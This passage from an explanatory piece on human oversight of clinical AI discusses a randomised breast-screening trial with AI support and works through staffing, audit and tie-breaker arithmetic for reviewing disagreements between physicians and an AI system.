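The difference in interval cancers could have been due to chance, but the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the 20% the trial allowed. Screening with AI also found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

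This is stronger evidence than any of the referral studies because it comes from a randomised trial that followed women for two years. The radiologists could see the AI's marks as they read, so their judgements were not separate from the AI's, but the results were still good. The trial tested the sorting and the marks together, so we cannot tell from it how much each contributed.

Sorting by risk also gives a second reader to high-risk cases that a disagreement rule would leave with one. If the first radiologist and the AI system both misjudge a mammogram with a score of 10, another radiologist still reads it. But a cancer that the system scores as 2 gets only one reader, so a programme that sorts this way should audit some low scores.

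### Staffing a referral service

To estimate the reviewer time needed, suppose the department with 20 disputes a day handles 200 cases a day. The physician and the AI system are both right in 176 and both wrong in four. The tie-breaker spends 10 minutes on each case reviewed, slightly less than the clinicians in Everett and colleagues' trial spent on a written case. The department also audits a random 5% of the 180 cases where the two agree.

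| What the tie-breaker reviews | Cases a day | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every dispute | 20 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 7 fewer errors than if the clinician always prevailed, or 3 fewer than if the AI did |
| A random 5% of agreed cases | 9 | 1 hour 30 minutes | About one shared error a week, if she recognises it |
| Every agreed case | 180 | 30 hours | At most 4 shared errors a day |

Reviewing cases where the clinician and AI disagree takes about half an hour for each error prevented relative to always following the clinician. Reviewing every case where they agree would take at least seven and a half hours for each error found. This supports giving disagreements priority for review by a colleague.

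The 5% audit would find few of the shared errors, but it would let the department estimate how common they are. In a month of 20 working days, the tie-breaker would audit 180 agreed cases, of which about four would be wrong. An auditor who approved all 180 would be right about 98% of the time but find no errors, like the screening tie-breaker who always answers "no cancer".

The auditor will also make mistakes. If she wrongly objects to 5% of the correct decisions and recognises three of the four errors, she will raise about 12 objections a month, of which only three will be justified. The department should check each objection with another reviewer or a later test before counting it as a shared error. It should also combine several months of results, because a rise from four errors to six in one month could easily be chance.

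### Urgent cases and scarce specialists

An emergency department with three urgent disputes a night needs only half an hour of a tie-breaker's work, but someone has to be available all night. Several hospitals could share one person who reviews scans remotely. If that is too slow, the physician should treat the patient first and get the second opinion afterwards. A colleague who reviews Dr. Parker's patient the next morning can still stop the anticoagulants or change the dose.

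Now suppose the department's tie-breaker is a specialist who has only one hour a day for this work. She can settle six of the 20 disputes, and the department follows the AI system in the other 14. If the department chooses the six at random, about seven disputes a day are settled wrongly, compared with eight if it always follows the AI system and five if she settles them all. Her hour prevents about one error a day. It would prevent more if the department sent her the kinds of findings on which she most often improves on the AI system.

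Giving the specialist more cases may not help if she is tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a program that tracks how much work a person has done and sends more cases to the AI as that person's accuracy declines. In this department, the AI is right in 60% of disputes, so the specialist stops being useful once she settles fewer than 60% correctly.

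A less expert colleague with more time may be just as useful. A general radiologist who settled 65% of disputes correctly and could take all 20 would leave seven wrong decisions a day, the same number as using the specialist for a single hour. The department could also have the general radiologist settle most disputes and pass the hardest six to the specialist.
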